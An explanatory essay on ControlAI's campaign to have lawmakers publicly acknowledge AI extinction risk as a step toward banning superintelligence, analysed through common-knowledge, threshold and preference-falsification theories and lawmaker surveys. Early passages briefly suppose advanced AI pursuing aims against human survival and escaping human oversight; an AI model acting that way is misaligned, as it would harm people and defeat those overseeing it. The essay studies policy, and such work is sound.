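# Public acknowledgment of extinction risk by lawmakers as a route to a ban on superintelligence

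## The strategy of public acknowledgment first and a ban second

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability at virtually all intellectual tasks, and several companies are trying to build it. Some campaigners want governments to forbid it because of what they call extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. ControlAI, a non-profit that began work in October 2023, is seeking a ban, but its staff first explain the danger to lawmakers one at a time and ask them to acknowledge it in public, by name. They expect a ban to become politically possible once enough lawmakers have done this and everyone can see that they have. This kind of account of how a campaign's actions are supposed to lead step by step to its goal is called a theory of change.

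Definitions of superintelligence vary, even within ControlAI's own material. *The Direct Institutional Plan* defines it as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign's home page, defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The legal definition in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* is based on effects and covers systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. A system might meet this definition without outperforming people at most things. Two lawmakers who both want action on "superintelligence" may therefore mean quite different kinds of system.

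The argument that AI could cause human extinction starts from the difficulty of controlling it. Developers train advanced AI systems instead of programming their behavior line by line, and they cannot reliably determine what a trained system will try to do. If such a system pursued aims that conflict with human survival, and was better than people at planning, persuasion and research, people might be unable to stop it. The ControlAI plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) states the premise: "We do not know how to control AI vastly more powerful than us." Researchers who do not expect extinction reject different parts of this argument. Some think developers can work out how to build superintelligence safely. Others regard AI as a normal technology that will have effects only as fast as people and institutions adopt it, which leaves time to correct mistakes. The disagreement depends largely on whether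 the first serious failures would be small enough to learn from, which nobody has settled. The heads of leading AI companies have signed a statement naming extinction as a risk, while continuing to build AI.

### The chain from a briefing to a treaty

Laid out in order, the strategy runs like this:

1. Campaigners inform lawmakers that superintelligence could cause human extinction.
2. The lawmakers they convince acknowledge the danger publicly.
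3. Acknowledgments accumulate until concern is common knowledge: lawmakers share it, know that their colleagues share it, and know that their colleagues know this too.
4. A country bans the development of superintelligence.
5. An international agreement extends the ban to everyone else.

Informing lawmakers about extinction risk will prompt them to act only if ignorance is what holds them back. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour call "basic awareness of the issue" the main bottleneck. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) They report that in most of their more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, nobody had ever explained extinction risk to the lawmaker. A commenter on the forum version of the plan, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, objected in terms of "mistake vs conflict theory", which attributes bad policy either to people's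 mistakes or to their conflicting aims. If conflicting aims are the cause, information alone will not change much.

Miotti and his co-authors think there is little conflict, since extinction would kill people of every party and income, though they grant that a ban means giving up economic and military advantages. Their argument works only for someone who already accepts that the risk is substantial. A minister who puts the risk at one in a thousand and hopes for large economic gains has a real conflict with a campaigner who puts it at one in three. So a briefing has to move the minister's estimate of the danger a long way, as well as supply missing information.

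A convinced lawmaker must also be willing to go on record, even if doing so brings ridicule or displeases party managers. What the lawmaker endorses matters too. UK supporters signed ControlAI's short *Campaign Statement*, which asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems but not for a ban. Britain is therefore further from a ban than the number of signatures alone suggests.

For the acknowledgments to create common knowledge, other lawmakers have to notice them, believe they are sincere, and find that speaking up has become safer as a result. A list of names on a campaign's website is public, but a backbencher who has never visited the site learns nothing from it.

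A national ban also depends on people whom the signatures do not directly reach. Miotti and his co-authors note that officials in the executive branch conduct international security negotiations and seldom take bold positions on their own. These officials respond to legislators, but also to colleagues, family, news coverage, polls and the prospect of the next election. Miotti and his co-authors conclude that awareness has to be pervasive, because a government will ignore a demand from one small faction. It also has to be awareness of extinction risk in particular, because a government that only vaguely dislikes AI will settle for half-measures once it sees the drawbacks of a ban. On this account, lawmakers' statements are one pressure among several, and a legislature with many worried backbenchers could still fail to move a cabinet. In a small test of this in September 2026, more than 70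 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill banning superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's answer that this was not the right approach.

Andrea Miotti and his co-authors argue that an international agreement can work only if the US and China conclude that joining serves their own interests, or if the countries behind the ban can deter everyone outside it from building superintelligence. Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, names nuclear non-proliferation treaties as the model, with inspections and sanctions as the tools.

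ControlAI's documents differ somewhat on how the last two steps, national measures and a treaty, fit together. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, countries pass their own measures first and then build pressure for a treaty. In the later budget paper, each government has to want an international prohibition from the outset, and national bills appear mainly as a way of carrying out a country's obligations under it. This affects how to judge progress, since a national ban is the milestone to watch for in the earlier version, but in the later one a government could contribute a good deal just by pressing other governments to negotiate.

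Miotti and his co-authors give the whole strategy roughly a 10 percent chance of success on a budget of $50 million a year and roughly 30 percent on $500 million, though they say these figures come mostly from gut feeling. If all five steps were equally likely to succeed, a 10 percent chance overall would mean that each had about a 63 percent chance, given that the earlier ones had succeeded. But the early steps look easier than the late ones. If informing lawmakers, getting acknowledgments and creating common knowledge each had a 90 percent chance, the national ban and the international agreement would still need about 37 percent each. Readers who think 37 percent is too high for an agreement that binds or deters both Washington and Beijing would put the overall chance below 10 percent.

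### Where the idea came from

The model for public acknowledgment is the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence open letter that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the chief executives of the top AI companies signed it. The statement's accompanying explanation says that its organizers wanted a short text that many could sign because people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

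The 2023 statement on AI extinction risk had little effect on politicians. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed such a statement when ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI's staff later met had never heard of the 2023 statement. Those who did hear of it were not much impressed that an expert had signed something once. Miotti and his co-authors write that to politicians this "sounds weak and almost fake", since people who really expected everyone to die would surely keep bringing it up.

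*A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, takes extinction risk as given and sets out a response meant to keep superintelligence from being a threat for at least 20 years, through coordination among countries rather than one country imposing its will. The Direct Institutional Plan, which ControlAI dates to March 2025, describes how to pursue that goal in two steps: design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process and persuade each of them to take a stance. The policies include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibitions on precursors such as automated AI research, and a licensing system for advanced AI. ControlAI invites anyone to copy the plan and carry it out without asking permission.

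ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* gives a reason to ask lawmakers for a public stance instead of lobbying quietly for the policies. It complains that for more than a decade, people who believed in extinction risk discussed it among themselves but used milder language with governments. It calls this "self-defeating", because if everyone who knows of a danger agrees not to mention it, their silence becomes the reason nobody acts. Public stances are also supposed to build momentum, with each one making the next lawmaker's decision easier. In the budget paper, Miotti and his co-authors describe every supporter as "creating common knowledge that lawmakers consider this an urgent issue".

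ControlAI also had a practical motive for the statement. Its briefings were going well but produced nothing that could build up over time. A statement gave staff something to ask for at the end of each meeting and a count of supporters to increase. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, Gabriel Alfour, who co-wrote the budget paper, argues that organizations should think about practical compromises only after politicians know about the risk, and that their public support for a campaign is one sign that they do.

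The argument from silence is good but limited. It is hard to see how a parliament could ban something on grounds that none of its members will mention, but acknowledgment could be necessary for a ban without leading to one. The case that it would lead to one depends on the claim about momentum, which concerns how lawmakers react to one another. ControlAI supports that claim mainly with its own experience of recruiting.

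### Who has signed and who has spoken

ControlAI claims the support of more than 125 UK lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian ones, out of more than 400 whom its staff have briefed in Britain, Canada, Germany and the US. It gives no date for these figures. lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a volunteer group with close ties to ControlAI, counted 125 UK supporters as of May 5, 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported "more than 125" on July 30. ControlAI had passed 110 in the UK by about the end of January, after some 14 months of work, or roughly eight names a month. From then until May it added closer to five a month, and the published total has hardly changed since. Rounding may hide some growth, and the staff have also turned to more ambitious goals than signatures.

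The 125 lawmakers include 32 members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The other 93 sit at Westminster and are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs, or 7 percent of the 650 in the Commons.

Canadian signers have agreed to a stronger version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls on Canada to negotiate an international regime prohibiting superintelligence. However, one MP signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs, so a large part of the Canadian total may reflect a single party's decision. ControlAI's German statement lists one supporter. For the US, ControlAI reports briefings, including 18 with members of Congress in person, but no tally of signers.

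ControlAI counts signatures and public declarations separately. When it had 120 UK signers, it had recorded 21 declarations. A declaration is a speech, article or major interview in which a lawmaker refers explicitly to AI extinction risk or to preventing superintelligence, and ControlAI counts it only if its staff briefed that lawmaker beforehand. One lawmaker could account for several declarations. Some lawmakers both sign and speak publicly. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who signed the statement, has since argued for a prohibition in a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Browne (2026) calls a prohibition something on which all governments should in principle be able to agree.

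A few lawmakers have gone further and proposed a ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, who signed the UK statement, introduced the British bill, which ControlAI had drafted, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The British letter to Burnham has a separate list of signatories and a stronger demand than the UK statement. Adding its 70-odd names to the 125 would probably count some people twice.

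Critics doubt that these numbers will lead to a ban, for four main reasons. A signature may carry no political risk and commit a lawmaker to nothing. Lawmakers may understand the technology too poorly to defend their position under questioning or to write a law that works. A demand that concerns only extinction may be too narrow to attract the many people who worry about AI for more immediate reasons, such as their jobs. And if one party takes up the cause, as the progressives behind the American bill have begun to do, the other may oppose it for that reason alone.

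## Why saying it in public could matter

ControlAI's strategy assumes that each lawmaker who speaks in public makes it easier for the next one to speak. Miotti and colleagues think this also works across borders, so that having more than 100 British lawmakers on record makes it easier for lawmakers elsewhere to take the same stance. They say little about why one politician's statement should change what another is willing to say. Philosophers, economists and sociologists have studied that question for decades, mostly in work on riots, revolutions and advertising, and their answers support part of ControlAI's assumption.

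### Two worried lawmakers

Suppose two backbenchers, Ellis and Moore, each privately believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. Either would say so if the other did, but neither wants to be the only one. Neither knows what the other thinks, so both keep quiet.

A campaigner then tells Ellis in confidence that Moore is worried, and tells Moore in confidence that Ellis is. Each now knows that they are both worried, but Ellis still has to predict what Moore will do, and doesn't know whether anyone has told Moore anything. If Moore expects to be alone, Moore will stay silent, and Ellis would be speaking alone. Moore has the same doubt about Ellis. The campaigner can go back and tell Ellis that Moore has heard, but then Ellis can wonder whether Moore knows about this second conversation, and each further visit leaves a similar doubt. Ellis and Moore can remove these doubts by telling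 each other in the same room that they are worried.

After the first private talks, Ellis and Moore have what philosophers call mutual knowledge, meaning only that everyone knows the fact. Common knowledge requires that everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think nobody else does. When one student says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but they all learn that the others know too.

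The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969. On Lewis's account, a public event can create common knowledge because people see it happen, seeing it gives each of them reason to believe that the others saw it, and they can all draw the same conclusion from it. They then have reason to believe every further level, even though nobody can think through an endless series of them. The game theorist Robert Aumann formalized the idea in 1976. In that framework, a person knows a fact if it holds in every situation that the person cannot rule out. Ellis cannot rule out a situation in which Moore has heard nothing, and that one possibility is enough to keep Ellis quiet.

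The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", because a group can also share a false belief in this way. For example, if many lawmakers signed an acknowledgment out of politeness, their colleagues might all come to believe that Parliament is worried when it is not.

The political scientist Michael Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, applied the theory to ceremonies, protests and advertising. In one of his examples, from the 1996 Republican primary, a firm working for Bob Dole telephoned more than 10,000 Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan. Dole's spokesperson defended the calls by saying that they matched the campaign's television commercials. Chwe replies that a voter who got a call had little idea whether anyone else had, while a voter who saw the commercial knew that other people were watching it too. ControlAI's one-on-one briefings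 are like the calls, because a lawmaker can leave one convinced of the danger and still know very little about who else is convinced. The request for a public signature is meant to give lawmakers that information.

### When speaking pays

Ellis and Moore face what Chwe calls a coordination problem, in which each person wants to act only if others act too. Suppose a lawmaker who speaks gains 2 points if enough colleagues also speak and loses 3 if they do not, while one who stays silent gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the chance that enough colleagues speak, the expected value of speaking is 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3. Speaking is therefore better than silence only when *p* is above 60 percent.

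The units are arbitrary, but the ratio matters. If the penalty for speaking alone fell from 3 to 1, a 34 percent chance that others would speak too would be enough. Campaigners can therefore reduce that penalty as well as make speaking up more popular. ControlAI's UK statement opens by citing Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chief executives, so even a lone signer can point to respectable people who have said something similar.

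Now suppose "enough" means 20 colleagues, and Ellis sees a 40 percent chance that this many will come forward. Speaking has an expected value of −1, so Ellis stays silent. Then a list of 15 names appears. Only five more colleagues have to come forward, so Ellis raises the estimate to 75 percent. The expected value of speaking is now 0.75.

Suppose instead that a campaigner privately tells Ellis that 15 colleagues are worried, and Ellis fully believes it. Those 15 have not spoken, and each faces the same calculation as Ellis. If they all still put the chance that others will speak too at 40 percent, none of them will speak. Ellis can work this out, and has learned a lot about what colleagues think but little about what they will do.

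The people on the list have already signed, so Ellis can count them without guessing what they expect of each other. Although ControlAI talks about common knowledge, a good part of the effect it hopes for requires only that the next lawmaker has seen the names. Common knowledge still matters for Ellis's audience, because fifteen fellow signers will not protect Ellis from a mocking journalist or an irritated party manager who has never heard of them.

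Private contact can work better if campaigners arrange it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of Chwe's in which four people will each join a revolt only if at least three of the four take part. If they stand at the corners of a square and each talks only with the two nearest, everyone knows of three willing people, including themselves, but nobody acts. The person in the north corner knows that east and west are willing but knows nothing about south. If south were unwilling, east would know of only one other willing person and would stay at home, so north cannot rely on east. The other three are in the same position. But if three of the four all talk with one another and the fourth talks with just one of them, those three will act, even though the number of conversations is still four.

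Someone organizing lawmakers could apply this directly by bringing them together, since three worried MPs in a meeting can do more for each other than a campaigner can by visiting each one separately. In Chwe's model, close-knit groups do best when people need only a few others to join them before they act. Looser networks of acquaintances do better when people need many others, because news travels further through those networks. A party group is close-knit, and the Bloc Québécois MPs, for whom one member signed, seem to have acted together.

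All this assumes that lawmakers want to speak if others do. Chwe distinguishes this from a free-rider problem, in which each person would prefer to let the others do the work. An MP who wants superintelligence banned but would like somebody else to take the ridicule has a free-rider problem, and a longer list of signers gives that MP a better excuse for not signing. Publicity does not solve this, because the MP would need a reward for signing or a penalty for not signing, such as pressure from constituents. It seems likely that the first few signers mostly want others to sign with them and that free-riding becomes more tempting later, but nobody has shown this for lawmakers and AI.

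### How one signature could lead to another

Ellis had to guess how many colleagues would speak. Lawmakers can also wait to see how many others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) worked out what happens when everyone waits like this. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before they will, the point at which they think the benefits of joining in start to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter wrote about riots but meant the model for any yes-or-no decision that depends on what others do.

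Suppose 100 lawmakers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must speak before that lawmaker will. The lawmaker with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the one with a threshold of 1, and those two are enough for the next, until all 100 have spoken. But if the lawmaker with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first lawmaker would speak, even though the group would be almost identical.

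If *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is at or below *x*, and *r* is the share who have spoken so far, then the share who will have spoken by the next round is *F*(*r*). The process stops when *F*(*r*) equals *r*. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people end up acting when the standard deviation (how widely the thresholds spread) is just below 12.2, but nearly all 100 do when it is just above 12.2.

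Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does. In the case of signatures, many lawmakers could be worried even if few sign, and a long list could consist mostly of lawmakers who do not care very much.

The outcome in which everyone joins is the fragile one. Granovetter drew random groups of 100 from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. In about half of them, nobody acted or only one person did, because the group lacked anyone with a threshold of 0 or 1. When he had people give extra weight to what their friends did, the chain that had reached all 100 most often stopped at one, while the chain that had stopped at one rarely got beyond five or ten. An election that replaces a few dozen members, or a quarrel among early supporters, could therefore change the result greatly even if nobody's opinion of AI changed.

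When a chain reaction stalls, campaigners can restart it by recruiting people directly. In the group that got stuck at one, they need to persuade only one more person, and it hardly matters whom. Once two people are speaking, those whose threshold is 2 will join, then the next, and eventually everybody. ControlAI is good at this kind of recruitment. According to Miotti and colleagues, about half of the UK lawmakers its staff brief go on to support the campaign.

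Direct recruitment also makes it hard to tell whether a chain reaction is taking place. Granovetter borrows an example from Max Weber, in which people on a street all put up their umbrellas at the same time because they are reacting to the rain, not to each other. If briefings convince lawmakers one by one, the number of signatures will grow whether or not earlier signatures have any effect. A chain reaction should speed up as the list gets longer, but the growth of ControlAI's British list has slowed. That is what one would expect if most signers were responding to their briefing, but it does not refute a chain reaction, because ControlAI's staff had also turned to other goals. A better test would be whether, among lawmakers of similar seniority and party, the share of those briefed who sign has risen as the list has grown.

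Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, but researchers can estimate them afterwards from the order in which people acted. Granovetter reports one attempt to turn such estimates into predictions. David Dozier studied the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages between 1964 and 1973. He used 18 villages to learn how women's characteristics related to their thresholds, then predicted the spread in the other five. The threshold model predicted better than ordinary statistical methods when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse otherwise. Nobody could have measured some of the characteristics beforehand, so even the good results overstate how well the model predicts.

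ControlAI could try the same with its British records before expanding elsewhere. It would have to account for the fact that lawmakers sign partly in the order staff meet them.

### Why silence is hard to read

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, added a reason why change can come as a surprise. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Because so many people are hiding the same thing, a government that looks unshakeable can lose its support after a small, otherwise unimportant rise in the opposition's apparent size. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applied the idea to the fall of communism. He argued that East Europeans had concealed what they thought of their governments and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

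People can badly misjudge each other's views even without a secret police. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 percent of white Americans favored racial segregation, but 72 percent believed that most white people in their area did. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, where many people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that few others do. If many lawmakers privately worry about extinction risk but believe that few of their colleagues do, publishing the names of those who are worried would correct that mistake, and the effect could be large.

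Kuran's theory is of little help in deciding whether lawmakers are hiding concerns about extinction risk. From outside, a legislature whose members hide their fear looks the same as one whose members have never thought about the risk. Using revolutions as examples also favors the theory, since discontent that never surfaced leaves much less of a record. And a British MP who mentions extinction risk faces some teasing and perhaps a slower career, a much milder penalty than East Germans faced for dissent. Because the penalty is mild, a worried MP might speak up if just a few others did. But this also makes fear of speaking out a weaker explanation of why so few do so now. Indifference would explain their silence just as well, and so would the ignorance that ControlAI says it meets in most briefings. Surveys and interviews are needed to find out whether lawmakers have hidden concerns.

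### Publishing names at once or waiting for a quorum

A campaign that collects signatures can publish each name as it arrives or hold all the names until an agreed number of people, a quorum, have signed. A quorum of only three solves the problem in the group that got stuck at one speaker. The lawmaker with a threshold of 0 signs, and so do the two with a threshold of 2, because each knows their name will appear alongside two others. Once the three names are published, the remaining 97 lawmakers follow.

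A quorum can also get past much wider gaps. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve around 25 with a standard deviation of 10, a list that publishes names one at a time stalls at about one. But 31 of them have thresholds of 20 or less, so they would easily reach a quorum of 20. Publishing those 31 names would bring the total to about 73, which would be enough to bring in nearly everyone else.

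The promise to wait also changes the calculation for each signer. Ellis saw a 40 percent chance that enough colleagues would join, and so expected to lose 1 by speaking. If the campaign publishes only when 20 colleagues have signed, Ellis loses nothing in a failed attempt unless the names leak. Even with a one-in-ten chance of a leak after a failure, Ellis can expect to gain 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.62, by signing. Ellis's colleagues can make the same calculation, so the chance that enough of them join is probably higher than 40 percent.

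While the campaign waits for a quorum, nobody outside it sees any progress, and lawmakers who would have spoken anyway lose months in which they could have been persuading others. If half of a 100-member chamber is indifferent, the campaign will never reach a quorum of 60, and it will have kept 50 willing people off the record. Attention may also fade quickly after a single launch. Miotti and colleagues credit the 2023 extinction statement with establishing common knowledge, but add that such a statement produces a temporary burst of coverage and that a continuing campaign is needed to hold attention.

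For a campaign starting in a new country, publishing a small group of names and adding to it regularly seems better than publishing a single name or waiting for a long list. Ten or 20 names from several parties would spare the first signers from standing alone, and would not take years to collect. The choice hardly matters any more in Britain, where the list has passed 100. It still matters in Germany, where ControlAI's statement lists one supporter and a legislator who signed now would have little company.

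### When a list fails to help

People notice who is missing from a list of signers. The German page illustrates this risk, but it applies to longer lists too. A British MP who thought a third of the Commons was worried might be discouraged to find that only 7 percent have signed. Whether the MP should be discouraged depends on how many MPs ControlAI asked. If about half of those briefed have signed, then no one has approached many of the missing MPs. ControlAI would do well to print the number briefed next to the number of signers, though MPs who accept a meeting may be more sympathetic than those who do not.

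Even an MP who visits a campaign's website reads the list alone, without knowing who else has seen it, so the list is not the kind of public event that Lewis had in mind. Chwe found that advertisers pay more per viewer for popular television programs. His explanation is that viewers of a popular program know that many other people are watching, which matters for products that people want more when others buy them. The closest equivalent in a parliament is a debate, where members listen together and can see who is speaking and who is nodding. Miotti and colleagues say that ControlAI prompted two debates on superintelligence in the House of Lords. Those debates may have done more to create common knowledge among peers than many extra names on the website would have.

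No form of publicity will help if most lawmakers would never speak, however many colleagues did. Granovetter regarded his model as in effect falsified wherever nearly everyone's threshold is either 0 or 100 percent, because then people are not reacting to each other. Some lawmakers may also lose interest as the list grows. Granovetter gives the example of diners choosing a restaurant, who are put off by an empty one but also by a long wait. Similarly, an ambitious MP may like being one of the first 20 people on an issue but see nothing to gain from being the 200th.

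### How much common knowledge is enough

Strict common knowledge is a very demanding condition, and a result by the economist Ariel Rubinstein makes it look impossible to satisfy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, two friends, Lizzi and Joanna, want to meet at whichever of two restaurants their favorite chef is working in that day. Each gains 2 if they meet there, but anyone who goes to the second restaurant alone loses 4, so the first is the safe choice. Only Lizzi knows where the chef is. When he is at the second restaurant, she e-mails Joanna, Joanna's computer automatically confirms the message, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost. Rubinstein proved that however many confirmations get through, two perfectly rational people will both go to the safe restaurant, as they would have without any e-mails.

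Most people would go and meet the chef after two or three messages. The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that people never have common knowledge in the strict sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he also thinks they can coordinate without it, because real people do not assume that everyone else is perfectly rational. Other philosophers dispute his first claim, but a campaign does not need to settle the dispute, since both sides accept that people manage to coordinate.

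In 1989, the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a more useful standard, common *p*-belief. Everyone must believe the fact with a probability of at least *p*, believe with at least that probability that everyone else does, and so on. They showed that people can coordinate without certainty if *p* is high enough. In the example with a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, *p* must be at least 60 percent, the same level as before. So Ellis and Moore each need to be only fairly confident, not certain, that the other is worried and fairly confident in return.

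A well-reported debate or a letter to the prime minister signed by 70 members could plausibly reach that level among people who follow politics for a living. Confidential chats probably could not, for the reason that kept Ellis and Moore quiet. The number of lawmakers needed also matters. If each colleague has a 90 percent chance of having noticed an announcement, independently of the others, a lawmaker can be 66 percent sure that four particular colleagues all noticed it, but only 12 percent sure that 20 particular colleagues did. The lawmaker can be much surer that at least 20 of 40 colleagues noticed. A campaign that needs 20 lawmakers to move together should therefore make sure that many more than 20 are paying attention when it publishes the names.

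## Finding out whether lawmakers are privately concerned

Publishing signatories' names can only reveal concern that already exists. A lawmaker who has never mentioned extinction risk may not have heard of it, may not believe it, may believe it but fear ridicule, or may believe it but have more urgent things to do. ControlAI hopes that each signature will draw out others, but whether this happens depends mostly on how many silent lawmakers believe in the risk and fear ridicule.

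### Asking in confidence

The most direct test is a confidential survey by someone with no stake in the result. It would ask lawmakers how likely they think it is that AI will cause human extinction, how they expect their colleagues to answer, and whether they would give their own answer in public. If many are worried, the other two answers would show whether they underestimate their colleagues' concern and whether they are hiding their own. The survey should also let lawmakers answer that they have never thought about the question, so that they aren't counted as disbelieving the risk.

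Nobody seems to have published such a survey of a national legislature. For Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), YouGov questioned 108 British MPs, chosen to reflect the make-up of the Commons, and only 23 percent felt they understood what AI would mean for society. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that 45 percent thought AI was developing too fast, while 22 percent disagreed. Even a random sample of that size could be off by about 9 points. The wording is a bigger problem, since an MP could think AI is developing too fast because of job losses or faked videos, without worrying about extinction. YouGov also finished its interviews on May 31, 2023, just after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, and many of those MPs lost their seats the following year.

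American surveys of policymakers are also scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) lists only one earlier study of what American policymakers think about AI, and that study also covered local officials. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, asking among other things whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. They e-mailed 7,355 legislators and got replies from 129 offices, just under 2 percent. Those who replied resembled state legislators as a whole, except that slightly more of them were Republicans, but they may still have differed in how much they cared about AI. If a third of legislators were worried about AI, and worried legislators were three times as likely to answer a survey on it, 60 percent of the replies would come from worried legislators.

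More recent surveys have covered other questions or other people. *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that 57 percent of the congressional aides polled wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules on AI, a view they could hold whether or not they feared extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* is more relevant. Over half of the 111 respondents put the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they would tolerate. However, the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and 93 percent of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. According to the Institute for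 Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 17 percent, or about 19 people, had experience in Congress as members, staff or employees of its support agencies. That is too few to say much about Congress.

Some lawmakers may not trust a promise of confidentiality, and a list experiment doesn't require them to. Half the respondents see four statements, the other half see the same four plus "AI could cause human extinction", and each person reports only how many they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30 percent agree with the added statement, but nobody can tell which individuals do. The method is imprecise with small samples. With 50 MPs in each half, and answers that typically differ from the average by one statement, the margin of error is nearly 40 percentage points. With 1,000 congressional aides in each half, it would be about 9 points, so the method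 suits staff better than members.

Interviews need fewer people and can bring out reasons. An interviewer should ask what worries a lawmaker about AI before mentioning extinction, since almost anyone will agree that extinction sounds bad. Retired members would be especially useful because they no longer have a career to protect. However, they may remember being more cautious than they were, because that is more comfortable than admitting they had never heard of the problem.

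### What campaigners hear in private

Most published accounts of lawmakers' private views come from people trying to change those views. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner where other guests raised the possibility of AI helping Iran with nuclear material. An elected official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping people out, and thought this could start in as little as three years. Soares also writes that some members of Congress had praised the book privately, but none would yet endorse it publicly.

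This is the best evidence of hidden concern, but it has weaknesses. Soares does not name the officials, so nobody can check with them. Most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment. He reports that other people have objected that politicians tell their supporters what they want to hear, which is plausible for a politician dining with people who work on AI danger. A politician could also sincerely praise a book without accepting its conclusion.

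By contrast, ControlAI's Leticia García Martínez, who briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, estimates that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used it for simple tasks. Some people also had reasons to doubt the danger, García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. One believed that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks, and a staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from 2026, the head of the think tank CeSIA also blames unawareness, guessing that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. The essay does describe people hiding their fears, but they are campaigners.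 About ten civil society organizations named no specific risk in a joint submission they drafted for an international consultation, though most of them had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI.

Politeness makes these meetings hard to interpret. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an advocate who held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff points out that staffers would never tell a visitor the meeting wasted their time. García Martínez therefore looks at what lawmakers do afterwards, such as signing the statement or introducing a colleague.

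Campaigners have made little of two figures on how often lawmakers sign. In May 2025, García Martínez reported that one in three lawmakers who had met with ControlAI had signed. A year later, after more than 160 meetings in all, lgonza and a co-author put the rate at 48.5 percent of those who had not already been supporters. If the two figures are comparable, about 24 of the first 70 lawmakers signed and roughly 54 of the next 90, or 60 percent. One would expect such an increase if a longer list of signatories made signing feel safer. But the staff had also become more practiced, AI had become more capable, and some lawmakers briefed early may have signed late.

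The other clue is that some lawmakers signed without first being briefed. The 48.5 percent excludes anyone who signed by e-mail or before a meeting began. On these figures, briefings account for about 78 of the 125 British signers, so more than 40 apparently needed only an invitation. They may already have been worried and waiting for a chance to say so, or they may have thought the statement was harmless. An independent researcher could learn a lot by asking them why they had not spoken earlier.

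### Comparing private views with public ones

A researcher who had lawmakers' confidential answers could compare them with the same lawmakers' speeches. Public statements by members of the US Congress have already been counted, though the counts depend on the criteria. *What Washington Says About AGI* identifies roughly 20 members who take artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work) seriously. One of them, the Arkansas Republican Rick Crawford, does not discuss extinction. The CeSIA essay finds 40 members, about 7 percent of Congress, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and only about three who push for safety even at some disadvantage to themselves.

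Those counts predate September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. The news could have given members who were already worried an excuse to speak. It could equally have led many of them to think about the subject for the first time. A big news story both informs people and gives them cover, so we can't tell from the surge which explanation is right.

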